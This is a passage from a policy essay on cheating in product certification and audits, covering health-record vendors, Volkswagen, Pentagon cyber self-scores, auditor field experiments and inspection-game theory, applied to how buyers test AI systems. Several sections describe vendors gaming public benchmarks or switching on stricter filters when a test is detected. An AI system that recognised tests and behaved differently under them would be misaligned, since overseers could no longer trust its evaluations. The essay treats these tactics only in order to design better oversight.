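At least two competitors allegedly passed the same certification in similar ways. One of them, Greenway Health, paid $57.25 million in 2019 to settle the government's claims. The government alleged that Greenway's product also lacked standard clinical vocabulary and that the company altered the software used in the test run to hide this from the certifier, according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $57.25 Million to Settle False Claims*. Greenway also allegedly knew that an earlier version miscalculated a figure doctors had to report to qualify for payments, and left the error uncorrected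 so that they would keep receiving the money.

The allegations against NextGen Healthcare are more detailed because the government quoted the company's internal messages. NextGen wanted to be certified before its competitors, but its record system was not ready. According to the Justice Department's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* (2023), developers put some of the missing functions into a temporary version of a separate add-on, which they built for the test and never meant to sell. The certifier asked in a questionnaire about any additional software used in testing, and NextGen allegedly left out the add-on. One employee called the approach "smoke & mirrors", and a manager later wrote, "It was always hacked to pass." The company's leaders reasoned that the add-on did not matter because they were submitting only the record system for certification. NextGen did not keep the temporary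 version, so investigators could not establish exactly what the software had done during the test.

NextGen received the certificate in March 2013 and released the product to customers that fall, still without everything it needed. A newer version of the add-on could provide some of what was missing, but NextGen could not tell doctors they needed it without revealing what it had done in the test. The company paid $31 million in 2023 in a settlement that also covered alleged rewards to customers for recommending the product, according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor NextGen Healthcare Inc. to Pay $31 Million*.

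If the allegations are right, the weakness was in the certification scheme and wasn't unique to eClinicalWorks. All three cases concern the same edition of the criteria, and they don't show how many vendors cheated. The US attorney's office in Vermont handled all three, which may mean only that its prosecutors had learned where to look.

People who worked with the product exposed the problems at eClinicalWorks and NextGen, unlike most of those at the military suppliers. NextGen's relators were two nurses who used its software in South Carolina's prisons. A nurse notices when a system will not record what it should, whereas a submarine's crew has no way to tell that the steel is too brittle. Users of an AI product could also notice that a chatbot gives poor answers in Spanish, but they would be much less likely to notice that one stranger in fifty can get it to reveal someone's records.

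Volkswagen used the same method outside procurement. Software in its diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and switched the pollution controls fully on, then reduced them on the road. Regulators became suspicious after university researchers measured the exhaust during ordinary driving. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017. The emissions test was harder to game than a script with 16 drugs, because the car had to produce clean exhaust while someone measured it. But the software only had to detect the test, which is possible whenever a test looks different from normal use.

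### Scores that suppliers gave themselves

The Pentagon faced a simpler problem with its suppliers' cybersecurity. Companies that hold sensitive but unclassified defense information, such as drawings of parts, must apply 110 security controls listed by the standards agency NIST, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. According to the Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*, this obligation dates from 2017 and covers both prime contractors and subcontractors. For years, the usual evidence of compliance was a score that suppliers calculated themselves and filed in a Pentagon database.

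A supplier starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each missing control, depending on how serious the gap is. Deductions can total 313, so scores run from 110 down to -203, the range given in Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program*. A score of zero is therefore better than it sounds, since the supplier has lost only about a third of the points it could lose.

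MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company with Army and Air Force contracts, filed a score of 104 in January 2021. It had deducted six points, which meant it was missing about six controls at most. In May 2022 it hired a cybersecurity consultant to look for gaps, and in July the consultant gave it a score of -142, according to the Justice Department's settlement agreement (2025). Only 22% of the controls, or about 24 of the 110, were in place.

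It is hard to believe that MORSECORP dismantled some 80 controls in the 18 months between the two scores, though a company's security can decline in that time. The company also admitted that for the three years up to the day it filed the score of 104, it had no consolidated written plan describing the systems it was scoring.

MORSECORP then left the 104 in the database for almost eleven months, until it filed a new score on June 15, 2023, according to JD Supra's *Cybersecurity Enforcement*. In March 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million and accepted responsibility for the facts, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) notes that this was the ninth settlement under a cybersecurity-fraud initiative the department announced in 2021. Crowell & Moring's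 *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls it the first based on a contractor's failure to correct a filed score after an outside assessment produced a lower one.

This precedent could discourage other suppliers from commissioning similar reports, because the consultant's report put the company on notice. The False Claims Act partly guards against this by counting deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but it is harder to prove that a company avoided learning about a problem than that it read a report.

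Two later settlements show that the problem extended to large, experienced suppliers. Honeywell Aerospace agreed in September 2026 to pay $2,042,518 over allegations that one of its networks did not meet the requirements from April 2020 to December 2023. Rachel Tenney, a former employee, brought the suit and received $375,823, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M to Settle False Claims* (2026).

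ILC Dover and its affiliate ILC Astrospace agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million to settle allegations that, between 2018 and 2024, they kept sensitive data with a cloud company that lacked proper safeguards and did not write or update some required security plans. The whistleblower who brought the case, ILC's former director of cybersecurity Philip Root, will receive $2.35 million (Starks, 2026, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government over allegedly failing to meet*). The parent company, Ingersoll Rand, settled without admitting liability. It said it learned of the matter after buying ILC Dover in June 2024 and had the company in compliance by October.

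The public allegations against Honeywell and ILC concern missing controls and do not include a false score. A former employee also brought the case against Swiss Automation, a small machining company in Illinois that paid $421,234. Outsiders rarely see a supplier's network, so the government relied heavily on people who had worked for the suppliers.

### The move to outside certification

The Defense Department's inspector general warned the Pentagon about self-reporting before any of these settlements. In an audit of contractors' networks published in July 2019, the auditors found that companies did not apply the required controls consistently. Some used weak passwords or lacked a second proof of identity at login. Contracting offices were also not verifying suppliers' security before awarding contracts.

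The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which mostly keeps the old controls but changes who checks them. The program's final rule, published in October 2024, sets three levels based on the sensitivity of the information a supplier handles.

| Level | Requirements | Who assesses | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic safeguards | The supplier | Every year |
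| 2 | The 110 controls | Usually an accredited outside assessor; the supplier itself for some contracts | Every three years |
| 3 | The 110 controls and 24 stricter ones | Government assessors, after an outside Level 2 certificate | Every three years |

At every level, a senior company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. A supplier with minor gaps can get a conditional Level 2 certificate if it scores at least 88 and closes the gaps within 180 days. MORSECORP's score of 104 might have qualified, but its score of -142 would have been 230 points too low.

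The Pentagon is introducing the requirements in stages, under a schedule it adopted in 2025. On November 10, 2025, new contracts began to require self-assessments. In November 2026, about nine years after the controls became mandatory, the Pentagon was set to start requiring Level 2 certificates from outside assessors instead. Level 3 was set to follow in November 2027, and full application in November 2028. Some older contracts will continue without a certificate for a while.

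Suppliers object to the cost. The Pentagon estimated that an outside Level 2 assessment would cost a small company a little over $100,000 per three-year cycle, which is a lot for a machine shop with one defense contract. The department replies that this figure covers only the assessment. Companies have had to pay for the controls since 2017, so a supplier that faces a large bill for them now was probably not complying before. That is a good answer to complaints about the price of the controls, but it does not help suppliers that have complied all along and must now pay to prove it. Some of these suppliers may leave the defense business.

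The other complaint is that there are too few assessors. The Pentagon expected more than 76,000 companies to need an outside Level 2 certificate eventually, but only dozens of organizations could issue one when the program opened. The phased schedule spreads the demand over several years, and contracts that allow self-assessment reduce it a little. But a shortage creates pressure to approve assessors quickly. In January 2025 the inspector general reported weaknesses in how the program authorized them.

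### Cybersecurity rules as a model for AI procurement

CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, argues that these cybersecurity rules are a model for buying AI. The federal government buys so much that its security framework became a standard for other governments and industries, and CSET thinks the government could spread good AI practice the same way. It recommends grading AI systems by risk and reserving compliance audits for those that justify the expense. Outside auditors would make up for the government's shortage of experts, but officials would make the final decision.

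Much of this is sensible, and grading by risk also addresses part of the suppliers' complaint about cost. The evidence that the approach worked is weaker. CSET credits the procurement rules with getting more companies to adopt good practices, which may well be true, but MORSECORP also claimed to have adopted the framework, with a score of 104. CSET lists the balance between trust and verification among the difficulties. The later correction is more worth copying than the whole history, since a government that repeated all of it would begin with almost a decade of self-scoring.

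Some requirements for AI suppliers closely resemble security controls. A contract can require a developer to save the version it tested, log every test run, limit who may change the system's instructions, and tell the buyer when the model changes. An assessor can check these through records and interviews, and could use the same list for years. The duty to correct an outdated score is also easy to apply to a safety report on an old model.

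The Pentagon can publish all 110 controls without weakening them, because a supplier that installs everything on the list has done what the buyer wanted. Test questions for an AI model are only a sample of what the buyer cares about, so a supplier that studies them can prepare for the sample and ignore the rest. eClinicalWorks allegedly did this with its 16 drugs, and AI developers can do it with public benchmarks. The health-record scheme is therefore a closer precedent for testing AI models than the Pentagon's, and it went badly even though the tester was independent.

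The three-year certificate does not transfer well to AI either. CMMC requires a yearly affirmation because company networks change, but a login rule that worked in March will usually work in June. A new model version can behave differently on any question, including those the old version handled well. If an AI assessment cost $100,000, like the one for a small defense supplier, and the developer released a new version every month, assessing each version would cost $3.6 million over three years. Automated tests would greatly reduce that cost, and a buyer could reserve the full assessment for major releases, but somebody would have to decide which releases are major. If the supplier decides, the buyer must again rely on the supplier's word.

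CMMC also lets the supplier choose its assessor and has the supplier pay for the assessment. CSET proposes giving the government the final say, which would stop an auditor from approving a product alone. Officials would still rely on the auditor's report, though, and eClinicalWorks managed to replace the people who wrote reports on it while a federal inspector general was reading those reports.

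## Field experiments on auditors, inspections and self-reports

A company that picks and pays its own assessor can influence what the assessor writes. Economists have measured how much this matters in ordinary business, which lawsuits can't show, by repeating measurements that companies and officials had reported and comparing the results.

None of the five main studies involved AI. Three were randomized experiments, on factories in India, village roads in Indonesia and tax returns in Denmark. Because stricter checks were assigned at random, any later difference between the groups probably came from the checks. The other two, on hospitals in Buenos Aires and air monitors in the United States, were observational, so other explanations are harder to rule out.

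### Gujarat's factory auditors

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. Auditors need technical degrees and must renew their certificates every two years. No firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off a firm that files false reports. But the regulator considered the audits useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

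Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. Chance put 233 plants under a reformed system, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

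- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that firm.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the tests and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. This kind of unannounced repeat by someone else is called a back-check.
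- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineering colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system. The auditors did not know about these checks in advance, and the results did not affect their pay, so the comparison shows how they behaved when they expected nobody to check their work.

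Under the old system, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but back-checkers found that only 56% were, so 29% of all readings falsely showed compliance. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit and 7% above it. The back-checkers found only 19% in that band and 59% above the limit.

The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor has no reason to hide a good result from a client, so the researchers suspect that auditors wrote down numbers just under the limit because it was cheaper than measuring. Some of the invented results therefore made clean plants look dirtier than they were.

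The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Auditors at the reformed plants still reported 39% of soot and dust readings just below the limit, while back-checkers found 14% in that range.

### The same auditors under two systems

Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself to test whether the better terms had simply attracted more honest auditors. The same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the reform than at plants that had hired it themselves. A firm might have sent its more careful staff to the reformed plants, but it would have done so because of the reform.

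This comparison also makes it unlikely that extra money alone made auditors more honest, since a firm could have used that money for its work at both kinds of plant. The comparison within firms shows a difference in the same direction on a stricter measure, the gap between each auditor's reading and the matching back-check, but chance could more easily explain that difference.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts produced the results, because every reformed plant got all four. There were too few plants to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. They reason that an auditor whose work nobody checks can take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If back-checks are the only change, auditors who want repeat business still benefit from a reputation for leniency. And an assigned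 auditor still can't afford laboratory work if the fee doesn't cover it.

The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other changes, so there is some evidence of its separate effect. Auditors at reformed plants had reported falling pollution through the first year, and the pollution they reported jumped when the bonus started. Anything else that changed at those plants at the same time could also explain the jump. Back-checks may also have had a separate effect, since auditors at ordinary plants became more accurate after a recent back-check, though the researchers call this evidence tentative.

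An agency that adopts only one part, such as random assignment, therefore can't count on an 80% improvement. In January 2015, Gujarat's regulator changed its rules to assign auditors at random and double-check their work, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study.

### What honest reports did to pollution

About six months after the last audits, pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. The reduction was large because, for one common measure of water pollution, a standard deviation at plants that discharged without further treatment was nearly seven times the legal limit.

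Water pollution fell, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The size of the average effect depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the average effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give good reasons to think those readings were real.

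The dirtiest plants were the most likely to be punished after an honest report. When the regulator found a reading more than ten times the limit, it ordered a power cut or warned of closure over 70% of the time. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Better audits changed plants' behavior where the regulator was likely to act on them. An agency that receives an honest report that a chatbot leaks data, but has no right to reject the product or withhold payment, should expect less change from the vendor.

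The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. They warn that their figure for the factories' own costs is incomplete, that two years is a short time, and that auditors and back-checkers might eventually learn to collude.

Better audits also don't help when plants fail to submit them. About 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a given year under either system, and the researchers suspect that especially dirty plants were among them.

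### Checks that come on a schedule

Gujarat's auditors made appointments, which gave a factory time to turn on its pollution controls before they came. The back-checkers arrived unannounced.

Under the Clean Air Act, some US air monitors take a reading only once every six days, on a fixed and publicly known schedule. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data and found that air quality was significantly worse on the other five days. The difference came from brief cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city was at risk of breaking the air-quality standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cuts.

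This evidence is observational but unusually persuasive. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for the air to get cleaner every sixth day, since traffic and factory work follow a seven-day week and weather doesn't follow a calendar.

The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) later examined whether intermittent monitoring caused officials to underreport pollution. Paul Bergstrand discussed the evaluation in Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026). He said that fine-particle pollution averaged 9% higher when monitors scheduled to run one day in three were off than when they were running. The difference was 4% for monitors that were supposed to run every day.

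The second figure is odd because daily monitors are scheduled to run every day. Monitors might break down more often in smoky weather. But regulators also tolerate some missing readings, and Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) point out in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* that this tolerance may give local officials a reason to choose when not to measure.

Scheduled tests of an AI service have the same weakness. A vendor that knows the test date and which account the tester will use can run a stricter filter that day. Testing from an ordinary user's account at times the vendor can't predict is closer to what Gujarat's back-checkers did.

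### Village roads in Indonesia

An inspection may also do little good if the inspectors are corrupt. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) tested this in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with public money, typically about $8,800 each. A village normally had a 4% chance of a central government audit. In randomly chosen subdistricts, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting.

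To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig ten holes in each finished road and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Some material is lost even when nobody steals, so Olken also built four short test roads to measure the normal loss. He then compared the estimated cost of each village's road with the amount the village reported spending.

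In villages without a guaranteed audit, about 28% of the money was missing. Guaranteeing an audit reduced this to 19%. The result for the roads alone is borderline statistically significant, but the evidence is stronger when attached works such as culverts and retaining walls are included. Olken's engineers finished measuring before the final audits, so most of the reduction seems to have come from the expectation of an audit.

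The officials who stole reported prices that matched market prices almost exactly and hid the missing money by exaggerating quantities. This was a sensible choice, because anyone can ask what a truckload of gravel costs, but checking how much went into a road means digging it up. A dishonest AI vendor would probably also report the easily checked facts correctly, such as the name of the benchmark and the date of the test, and mislead the buyer about something harder to check, such as how many times it ran the test.

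Even when an audit was certain, 19% of the money still went missing. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly matters such as an incomplete ledger or a missing tender document, which do not prove theft. The paperwork was still informative, because less money was missing in villages where the auditors found better records. Penalties also mattered, as missing money fell furthest, to about 6%, in audited villages whose head faced an election within two years.

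Some of the corruption may have shifted to favoring relatives in hiring. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road if the village faced an audit, a large difference given that only 30% of households had such work. Auditors did not check who was related to whom. Alternatively, project heads may have hired relatives because they trusted them to do a good job. Olken could not tell which explanation was right.

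### Relying on the public to notice

Olken also tested a cheaper alternative to auditors. Randomly chosen villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for the money, and some of these villages also received anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the total amount missing hardly changed.

Theft of wages did fall in the villages that received only invitations, probably because workers came to defend their own pay. Nobody had as much personal stake in the gravel. The comment forms reduced theft only where schools handed them out. Village officials who helped distribute the forms could favor their own supporters. A complaint form for a public chatbot would therefore probably work better if the agency ran it without involving the vendor.

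Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalyzed the experiment and, unlike the original study, found that participation greatly reduced missing spending in villages without a guaranteed audit. It had no such effect in villages with one. People may leave monitoring to the auditors once they know an audit is coming. This result needs more caution than Olken's main one, because dividing an experiment into smaller groups gives researchers more chances to find a pattern. If the result is right, an agency that announces outside testing of an AI system should not assume that users and employees will stay as watchful as before.

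### Hospital prices and Danish taxes

Inspections can lose some of their effect after the first months. When the city of Buenos Aires cracked down on corruption in its public hospitals in 1996 and 1997, the prices the hospitals paid for basic supplies fell by 15% in nine months. Prices then rose, but stayed 10% below their starting level (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2003, *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*). The crackdown applied to all the hospitals and was not an experiment, so something else could have affected prices during that period.

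The study also offers evidence on whether good pay keeps people honest. Higher wages made no difference in the first phase, when checks were most intense, but were associated with lower prices in the later phase, when checking was moderate. Well-paid employees have more to lose if they are caught, but this matters only if there is some chance of being caught, and the wage adds little if that chance is very high. This may also explain part of the Gujarat result, where auditors got higher fees and back-checks together.

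The Danish study *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) shows where checks are most useful. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

Tax evasion was close to zero on income that someone else reports to the authority, as an employer does with wages, but substantial on income that only the taxpayer reports. Earlier audits and threatening letters changed how much self-reported income people declared, but had no effect on their declarations of income that someone else reported.

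The experiment randomized the audits and letters, but not whether income was self-reported or already known to the tax authority. People who live on self-reported income may differ from employees in other ways. Still, the same tax return can include both kinds of income, and people have an obvious reason not to lie about a figure the authority already has.

Danish employers and Gujarat's auditors both reported as third parties. There was almost no tax evasion on the wages the employers reported, but the auditors' reports were often false. An employer usually gains nothing by hiding a worker's wages from the tax authority, whereas the auditors depended on the factories they audited for their next contract.

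### Back-checking an AI system

Much of the Gujarat reform could apply to AI testing with few changes. An agency, or several agencies together, could choose the tester, pay it from a common fund and have someone else repeat a sample of its tests. A buyer could also check the price, as the researchers did, because if a safety report costs less than the testing it describes, the tester probably skipped some of that testing.

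The largest difficulty is deciding what a back-check should measure. The amount of soot in a chimney has a true value, and the auditor and back-checker both measured it at the same spot with the same standard method. How well a chatbot protects personal records has no equally definite value, because it depends on who is attacking, how long they try and what counts as a leak. Two honest laboratories could reach different figures because one had a cleverer tester.

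Repeating exactly the same test avoids this problem, but it would not expose a product built to pass that test, as eClinicalWorks' software was. An agency would also need some held-out questions, and it would have to expect results on those to differ from the vendor's even when the vendor had reported honestly.

Chance can also make a back-check differ from the reported result. If a back-check of the benefits chatbot's model found 96% resistance in another 200 attempts, instead of the reported 98%, luck could easily explain the gap. If both tests had used 2,000 attempts, luck would be a very unlikely explanation, provided that the attempts were not near copies of one another. Large samples are easier to collect for AI than for factories, because a tester can run thousands of attempts automatically without sending anyone to collect samples. A tester could also copy Olken's test roads by trying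 the method on a system with a known failure rate, to learn how large an honest error can be.

Gujarat's accuracy bonus would need more changes for AI testing. It rewarded auditors for matching the back-check, which makes sense if both measure the same soot. An AI tester who found a serious weakness that the back-checker missed would look inaccurate and lose money. Paying for failures that a second tester can reproduce would be better, though it would give testers no reward for correctly reporting that a system is safe.

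Far fewer organizations can test an advanced AI model in depth than could audit plants in Gujarat. The experiment there could draw on 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, and more firms wanted to take part than it needed. The back-checkers came from a separate group of institutions that could never audit those plants, so they were not competing for the same clients. If only three organizations can test an AI model, its developer has a good chance of guessing which will come next, and each may hope to work for the developer later. Some have proposed a clearinghouse that assigns AI auditors, but it would have to deal with this shortage before random assignment could help much.

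Duflo and colleagues are not convinced that having so few firms, each with more reputation to lose, would keep auditors honest, since highly concentrated American audit and credit-rating markets have also produced unreliable reports when regulators did not watch them. They accept that an auditor may need more than a year with the same client if its business takes a long time to learn. This probably applies to AI developers, whose systems are much harder to understand than a boiler. A longer assignment would save money and produce better tests, but it would also give the auditor and the developer more time to become friends.

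## Economic theory of inspection, penalties and whistleblower rewards

The back-checkers in Gujarat repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings, but the experiment did not test whether a tenth would have been enough. An agency with a small testing budget needs to know the minimum number of checks that would be enough. In economic theory, that number depends on what a supplier gains by cheating, what it would lose if caught, and how likely the buyer is to catch it.

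### How large a penalty has to be

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968, treats crime as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offense if they expect more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. The offender keeps the gain either way and pays the penalty only if convicted. A company that cares only about its average profit therefore has no reason to cheat once the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain.

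Suppose skipping a safety test saves a vendor $2 million, and there is a 10% chance that the government finds out and makes it pay a penalty. A $20 million penalty would cost the vendor $2 million on average, the same amount it saved, so the penalty must exceed $20 million to deter it. A vendor that pays $20 million has a net loss of $18 million, because it still saved $2 million by skipping the test.

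Whether a penalty under the False Claims Act reaches that figure depends on how a court measures the damage. If the damage is only the $2 million cost of the missing test, the vendor could owe three times that, or $6 million, which deters it only if the chance of detection is above one in three. If the buyer paid $10 million for a product that was worthless without the test, the vendor could owe $30 million, and a 7% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. Settlements often come to less than the maximum, as Insect Shield's did.

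Delay also weakens a penalty. If a vendor can earn 7% a year on its money and expects to pay ten years later, the penalty must be about $39 million to deter it as much as an immediate $20 million would. A company also can't lose more than it has, so if it is worth only $5 million, the chance of detection has to be above 40% to deter it, however large the legal penalty. A young company that sells AI filters could easily be in that position.

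In Becker's theory, halving the chance of detection and doubling the penalty deters an offender who cares only about the average penalty just as well. Catching people costs money, while a fine only moves it from one party to another, so the cheapest policy would be very rare checks and enormous fines. Becker thought real offenders were different, because evidence on serious crimes in the United States suggested that they responded more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. Judges and juries may also be reluctant to convict when the punishment is extreme.

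### The inspection game

Becker's condition takes the chance of detection as given, but a buyer chooses how often to check based on how much cheating it expects. Game theorists study this as an inspection game. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to arms control in the 1960s.

In a simple version, the supplier either runs a required test or fakes it, and the buyer decides whether to check without knowing which the supplier did. A supplier that cheats gains *g* if nobody checks and loses *F* if the buyer catches it. A check costs the buyer *k* and averts a loss of *L* if the supplier cheated. The table takes *g* = 2 and *F* = 18 from the vendor example above and sets *k* = 0.5 and *L* = 10, all in millions of dollars.

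| | Buyer checks | Buyer does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier runs the test | Supplier 0, buyer −0.5 | Supplier 0, buyer 0 |
| Supplier fakes the test | Supplier −18, buyer −0.5 | Supplier +2, buyer −10 |

If suppliers are always honest, the buyer saves money by not checking. But then suppliers start to cheat, and the buyer has to check again. The only stable outcome is for the buyer to check at random and suppliers to cheat at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by behaving differently.

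Suppose a supplier gains *g* if it cheats and isn't checked, and loses *F* if it cheats and is checked. If the buyer checks a share *p* of contracts, a cheat earns (1 − *p*)*g* − *pF* on average. This is zero when *p* = *g*/(*g* + *F*), which is 2/20, or 10%. If a share *q* of suppliers cheat and a check averts a loss of *L* when it catches one, each check averts *qL* on average. A check that costs *k* therefore breaks even when *q* = *k*/*L*, which is 0.5/10, or 5%.

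The penalty affects only the first of these formulas. Doubling it to $40 million raises *F* to 38 and lowers the checking rate to 5%, but 5% of suppliers still cheat. If the buyer kept checking as often as before, suppliers would cheat less. But the buyer would then find too little cheating to justify the cost of the checks, and would cut them until cheating returned to 5%. The buyer still loses an average of $500,000 per contract, because losses from undetected cheating offset its savings on checks. Cheaper checks do reduce cheating. If an automated test cost $50,000, the cheating rate would be 0.5%.

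This result assumes that the buyer gets nothing from the penalty. If the agency that paid for the check also kept the $20 million, catching a cheat would be worth $30 million to it, and the cheating rate would fall to 1.7%. A contracting office whose penalties go into the general budget lacks that extra incentive.

Avenhaus and colleagues describe a better approach called leadership, where the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. If the buyer commits to checking slightly more than 10% of contracts at random, however honest suppliers seem, cheating loses money on average and a supplier does best to run the test. The buyer's average cost drops from $500,000 per contract to just over $50,000, all of it spent on checks. Higher penalties also become useful again, because doubling the penalty halves the number of checks the buyer has to promise.

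Keeping the promise is harder, because once suppliers behave, the checks find nothing and somebody will propose cutting them as waste. An agency that puts the rate of checks in its contracts, or gets it written into law, can resist such cuts better than one that reviews its testing budget every year.

von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, extended the analysis to inspections spread over time. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. The last condition matters for an agency that can afford only a few. If it promises two checks a year and the vendor has seen both by March, the vendor can do as it likes until December.

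### Paying insiders to report

Employees can also expose faked tests. If there is a 6% chance that an insider reports a faked test, the buyer needs to check only a little over 4% of contracts to raise the total chance of detection to 10%. But insiders often come forward after the government has accepted the product, so their reports can deter cheating even when they come too late to prevent the loss from a bad product.

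Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower who brings a successful case typically receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the government takes over the case and 25% to 30% if it doesn't. The awards in the eClinicalWorks and Wellman cases fit the lower range. Brendan Delaney received roughly $30 million, about 19% of the $155 million eClinicalWorks settlement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Bradley Keller received $90,000 of Wellman's $500,000, or 18%, Whistleblowers Blog reported.

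A whistleblower reward of $30 million can make up for a lost career, but one of $90,000 probably can't, even if both are similar percentages of what the government recovers. Suppose an engineer expects to lose $400,000 in pay by reporting a fake test, and has a one-in-four chance of winning 18% of the recovery. Reporting pays only if the government would recover about $9 million or more. Percentage rewards therefore give insiders little reason to report fraud on small contracts, and the contract for an AI component can be small even when the component is part of an important system.

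Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, provide the best-known evidence on whether rewards work. They studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news items per case to find out who first exposed each one. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, and industry regulators and the media 13% each. Outside auditors exposed 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of financial reporting, only 7%.

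In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The government pays for much of American health care, so employees there are more likely to qualify for a reward. The gap remained after adjusting for other differences between industries. But the comparison isn't an experiment, and health-care employees may simply see more of the fraud.

Rewards have to compensate employees for the damage that reporting can do to their careers. In the sample, 45% of employee whistleblowers stayed anonymous. Of those who gave their names, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Successful relators, the whistleblowers who sue on the government's behalf, collected $46.7 million on average, but the companies involved were very large. The researchers found no evidence that the whistleblower protection in the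 Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud, had any effect. Laws that protect AI companies' staff without paying them may therefore bring in fewer reports than their sponsors hope.

Auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client than those who kept quiet, and there was no sign that they gained other clients in return. But the share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new professional standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud. The scandals themselves may have made auditors more careful, but the increase is still a reason to give outside testers an explicit duty to report what they find.

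These figures apply only roughly to product tests. The sample came from shareholder lawsuits, nearly all of which settled without an admission. Like the cases of falsified steel and aluminum, it includes only frauds that somebody exposed. The researchers also could not rule out that employees had secretly tipped off some of the journalists and others who got the credit, so the true share of frauds exposed by employees may be higher.

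### The latest figures on qui tam suits

Whistleblowers account for most of the money the government recovers under the False Claims Act. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics* show $6.89 billion in settlements and judgments in fiscal 2025, of which $5.34 billion came from whistleblower (qui tam) suits. Whistleblowers received $330 million, about 6% of the qui tam total. This is well below the statutory minimum because the total includes large judgments that defendants have not yet paid. TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, an article from a group that supports whistleblowers, cites judgments of $1.6 billion against Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, and $290 million against CVS Caremark, both on appeal. Since October 1986, whistleblowers have received nearly $10 billion of $61 billion, or about 16%.

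Only 41 of the record 1,297 qui tam suits that year concerned the Defense Department, fewer than half as many as in the peak year of 1995, so the record total does not show that more engineers are reporting faked tests. Most of the growth since 2024 was in suits unrelated to defense or health care. TAF Coalition says that the Justice Department seems to attribute the growing number of suits to "data miners" who use AI to search public data for signs of fraud. Data miners can find a company that claimed two loans it was not entitled to, but they are unlikely to find a falsified test log because such logs are rarely public.

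Casey and Niblett, in *Noise Reduction*, argue that a good whistleblowing system must produce strong information that would otherwise get lost among weak tips. They model how qui tam suits, which go through a court, could do this better than tips to an agency. A person who has to find a lawyer and file a complaint has some reason to drop a weak claim. Data miners may weaken this deterrent, since software lets them look for many possible claims at once at little expense.

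### What a relator has to prove

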